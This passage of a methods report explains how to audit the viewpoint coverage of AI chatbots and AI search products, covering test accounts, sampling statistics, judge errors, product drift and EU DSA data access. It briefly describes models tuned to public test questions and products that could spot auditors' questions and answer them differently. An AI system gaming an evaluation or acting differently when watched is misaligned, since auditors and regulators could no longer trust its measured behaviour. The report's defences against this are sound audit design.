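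These tests measured accuracy and sources, so they don't show how much viewpoint coverage differs between the API and the product. A team can measure that difference by running perhaps 50 questions through both. The API is still useful for trying out questions and scoring rules, but the main results should come from the product.

#### Test accounts

Wang and colleagues describe a set-up that other teams could copy:

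1. They opened several new accounts with each company, on the same subscription and with the same settings.
2. They switched off memory, chat history and, where possible, web search.
3. Each run started in a browser with no stored data, and each question in a new chat.
4. Software waited until every product was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds.
5. They ran every question five times, rotating between accounts.

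An audit of AI search would leave web search on. One research team asked no more than 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, asking 100 questions three times in each of nine combinations of wording and profile would take 54 hours per product.

The type of account affects whose experience the audit represents. Wang and colleagues paid for subscriptions, whereas Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but about 50 million consumer subscribers, so a study of paid accounts describes the experience of a small minority. Logged-out sessions avoid that problem, but they have no memory, so they can't show how ChatGPT responds to someone who has used it for a year.

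#### Donated data

To study real chat histories, researchers need volunteers who share their chats or install a browser extension like the one Robertson and colleagues used to record Google results. These volunteers may be more interested in politics or less worried about privacy than other users. They also ask different questions from one another, so when one person gets a narrower answer than another, the question may be the reason.

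Volunteers can instead put a standard set of questions to their own accounts. Encarnación and colleagues report that Wang, Ho and Koyejo did this in 2025 with 13 prompts and found that logged-in users got answers that differed from the API's. This method combined with blank test accounts is probably the best available test of personalisation. The set should be short because the questions may enter the volunteer's stored history and affect later answers.

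### More questions or more runs?

Suppose an audit asks 100 questions ten times each. Average coverage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, and coverage varies between runs of the same question with a standard deviation of 0.15. These figures are illustrative. The standard error, which measures how far the overall average is likely to be off by chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{Q \times R}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{100} + \frac{0.15^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0254$$

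where *Q* is the number of questions, *R* is the number of runs per question, and the two σ terms are the standard deviations between questions and between runs.

| Questions | Runs each | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.0265 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0254 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.0252 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.0183 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.0180 |

Doubling the number of runs barely reduces the standard error, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Doubling the number of questions cuts it to about 0.018. Asking 200 questions with five runs each does nearly as well and requires no more answers than the original design.

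Each new question needs its own reference set, though, and with a survey like OvertonBench's, another 100 questions would take roughly 2,000 people. Besides improving the average, extra runs show how much answers vary by chance and which viewpoints appear only occasionally. A sensible compromise is three to five runs for every question and 20 or more for a small subset.

Treating all 1,000 answers as independent is a common mistake. It would give a standard error of 0.0092, nearly three times too small, because ten answers about rent control provide little information about answers on immigration. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake when they estimated the uncertainty in their agreement scores. They repeatedly drew random samples of whole questions, with all the answers to each, and recalculated the scores.

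Comparing products takes less data if every product gets the same questions, because some questions are hard for all of them and this shared variation cancels out. If two products' average scores correlate at 0.8 across the 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.017. With a separate set of 100 questions for each product, it would be 0.036. The best and worst models in OvertonBench were 0.07 apart, a gap that would be clear with shared questions but borderline with separate sets.

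Before collecting data, the team should decide the smallest difference it wants to detect. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in accuracy, roughly 50% versus 60%. That number applies to comparisons with a fixed benchmark. Comparing two independent groups of questions would take about 390 in each. The researchers treat 197 as a minimum that may not be enough for every comparison.

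### Padding, mistaken judges and changing products

#### Gaming the score

Once companies care about a coverage score, they can raise it without informing readers any better. An answer can cover every viewpoint but give most of its words to one, as the lopsided text on rent control does. Reporting the effective number alongside coverage reveals this imbalance. The judge should also count a viewpoint only if the answer states both the position and the reason for it. People who hold the view should rate a sample of the answers, because a token mention might include a reason but is unlikely to satisfy them.

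Companies can also tune their models to a public set of questions, deliberately or by accident. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark scores rise when a model has seen the test items, or close paraphrases of them, during training. The team can publish its method and some of its questions, keep the rest private and replace part of the set in each round. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would then suggest tuning. With the illustrative figures above and 100 questions of each kind, the difference would have to be at least about 0.07 to distinguish it from chance.

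#### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a viewpoint that is in the answer or credit one that isn't. Suppose true coverage is 0.40, and the judge recognises 90% of the viewpoints present but also credits 20% of those that are absent. Measured coverage is then

$$0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

If people have scored enough answers to estimate both error rates, the team can work backwards:

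$$\text{true coverage} = \frac{0.48 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.40$$

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every product. The judge may not, for instance if one product writes vague sentences that could express several viewpoints. People should therefore check answers from each product, and the team should calculate separate error rates if the judge's errors differ between products.

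The errors that human reviewers find also depend on which answers they check. In the study by Wang and colleagues, reviewers agreed with the automated scoring on 98.7% of 1,280 items. But on most of the tests they reviewed only answers that the software had marked as wrong or could not read, so they would seldom have caught a wrong answer marked as right. In an audit of coverage, the equivalent error is crediting an answer with a viewpoint it doesn't contain, which was also the main error of PluralEval's judge. A random sample of all the judge's decisions would reveal both these errors and viewpoints the judge missed. Agreement will probably be lower than 98.7%, since recognising a viewpoint is harder than checking a multiple-choice answer.

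#### Products that change during the study

Companies often update their models silently, so even a named model is "a moving target", as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) puts it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, describes an example from search in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* The group easily got AI Overviews about the German government one September, but in later tests overviews on political topics were less common. It couldn't tell whether its own complaint to the regulator was the reason.

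Sources can change even faster. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the pages that AI search products cited for the same prompts on two consecutive days in June 2026. Average turnover was 67%, where 0% means an identical list and 100% an entirely new one. The study used only 15 commercial prompts, and Tannenbaum's company works to make brands visible in AI search. Some of the turnover is ordinary variation between runs, which would have appeared within a single day.

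To separate the two, a team can choose about ten anchor questions and ask them several times every day. If the anchor scores jump on one date and stay there, the product has probably changed, and the team should report the periods before and after separately. It should also keep the main collection period short and ask all products the same question at the same time. Otherwise it might test one product before an election debate and another after it.

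Auditors also need to check the raw data. Tannenbaum found that the records for 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates, which could have been misreported as perfect stability. The duplication might have come from stored answers, a collection error or identical output, so Tannenbaum left that comparison out.

### Who can obtain the data?

Outsiders can record answers, but they can't see every document a product retrieved or its users' histories. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to such data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

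The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, so they do not yet apply as of early December 2026. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. They consider it unsettled whether the rules also cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. The DSA requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems", which could include the chat function, but the Commission has not designated that function separately.

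Google Search and Bing were already on the DSA's list of designated search engines. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of its search service, but how the DSA's duties apply to them is still disputed. In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to assess both under the DSA after a complaint from newspaper publishers, according to Reuters' *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). The DSA gives researchers no access to data from services outside the list. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) names only Google, Bing and ChatGPT as designated search engines, which leaves out Perplexity and Claude.

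#### Two routes to the data

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out two kinds of access, both under Article 40 of the DSA and both for research on systemic risks in the EU:

- Public data (Article 40(12)): researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.
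- Non-public data (Article 40(4)): researchers must also belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the company's home country decides, normally within 80 working days.

The first route suits social media posts better than generative answers. A chatbot writes each answer on request and usually shows it to one person, so it isn't obvious what counts as public. Companies and researchers already disagree about what counts as public for other kinds of data, according to Bruns's report of a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

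The second route could supply much of the information an audit lacks, such as the documents a product retrieved, the share of questions for which it searched, and the dates of updates and product experiments. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold. Bruns describes these catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial, but researchers may also request data that they don't list. The Commission designated Reddit on the same day as ChatGPT, so researchers may eventually be able to ask which comments Reddit Answers reads but does not list.

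So far the second route has produced little. Applications opened in late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports that they had approved none by mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that month that AlgorithmWatch was already using this access to study AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only an application, in which it asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page.

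DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team whose application for TikTok data was refused. The team applied on the first day and waited until 19 February 2026 to learn that it had failed five of seven conditions, including proving its researchers' status and showing that it could keep the data secure. Two of its members had taken part in an official trial of the procedure, so a first-time applicant should expect to need more than one attempt. An audit planned for 2027 shouldn't depend on this data.

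#### What companies publish

Under the Digital Services Act, designated companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and pay for independent audits. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Act expressly names media pluralism. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). A finding that an AI search product regularly leaves out minority viewpoints would be relevant to these duties, although the Act sets no minimum for viewpoint coverage.

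In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that companies now discuss generative AI across all the harms they assess. Their examples include self-harm, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, sexual images and fake reviews, but not the range of viewpoints in answers. Some of the 2026 reports had not been published by the start of December. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the reports do not show whether companies keep users safe. They have built a public library where researchers can search the reports. It matches exact words, so a search for "media pluralism" will miss a passage about "diversity of sources".

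OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their own tests of political bias, but these mainly measure neutrality, not viewpoint coverage.

*Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health chatbots, proposes that regulators require companies to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. This would make large audits much cheaper and could remove most of the difference between the API and the website. But companies could then recognise the auditors' questions and treat them differently, so auditors would still need to repeat a random sample of the questions through ordinary accounts.
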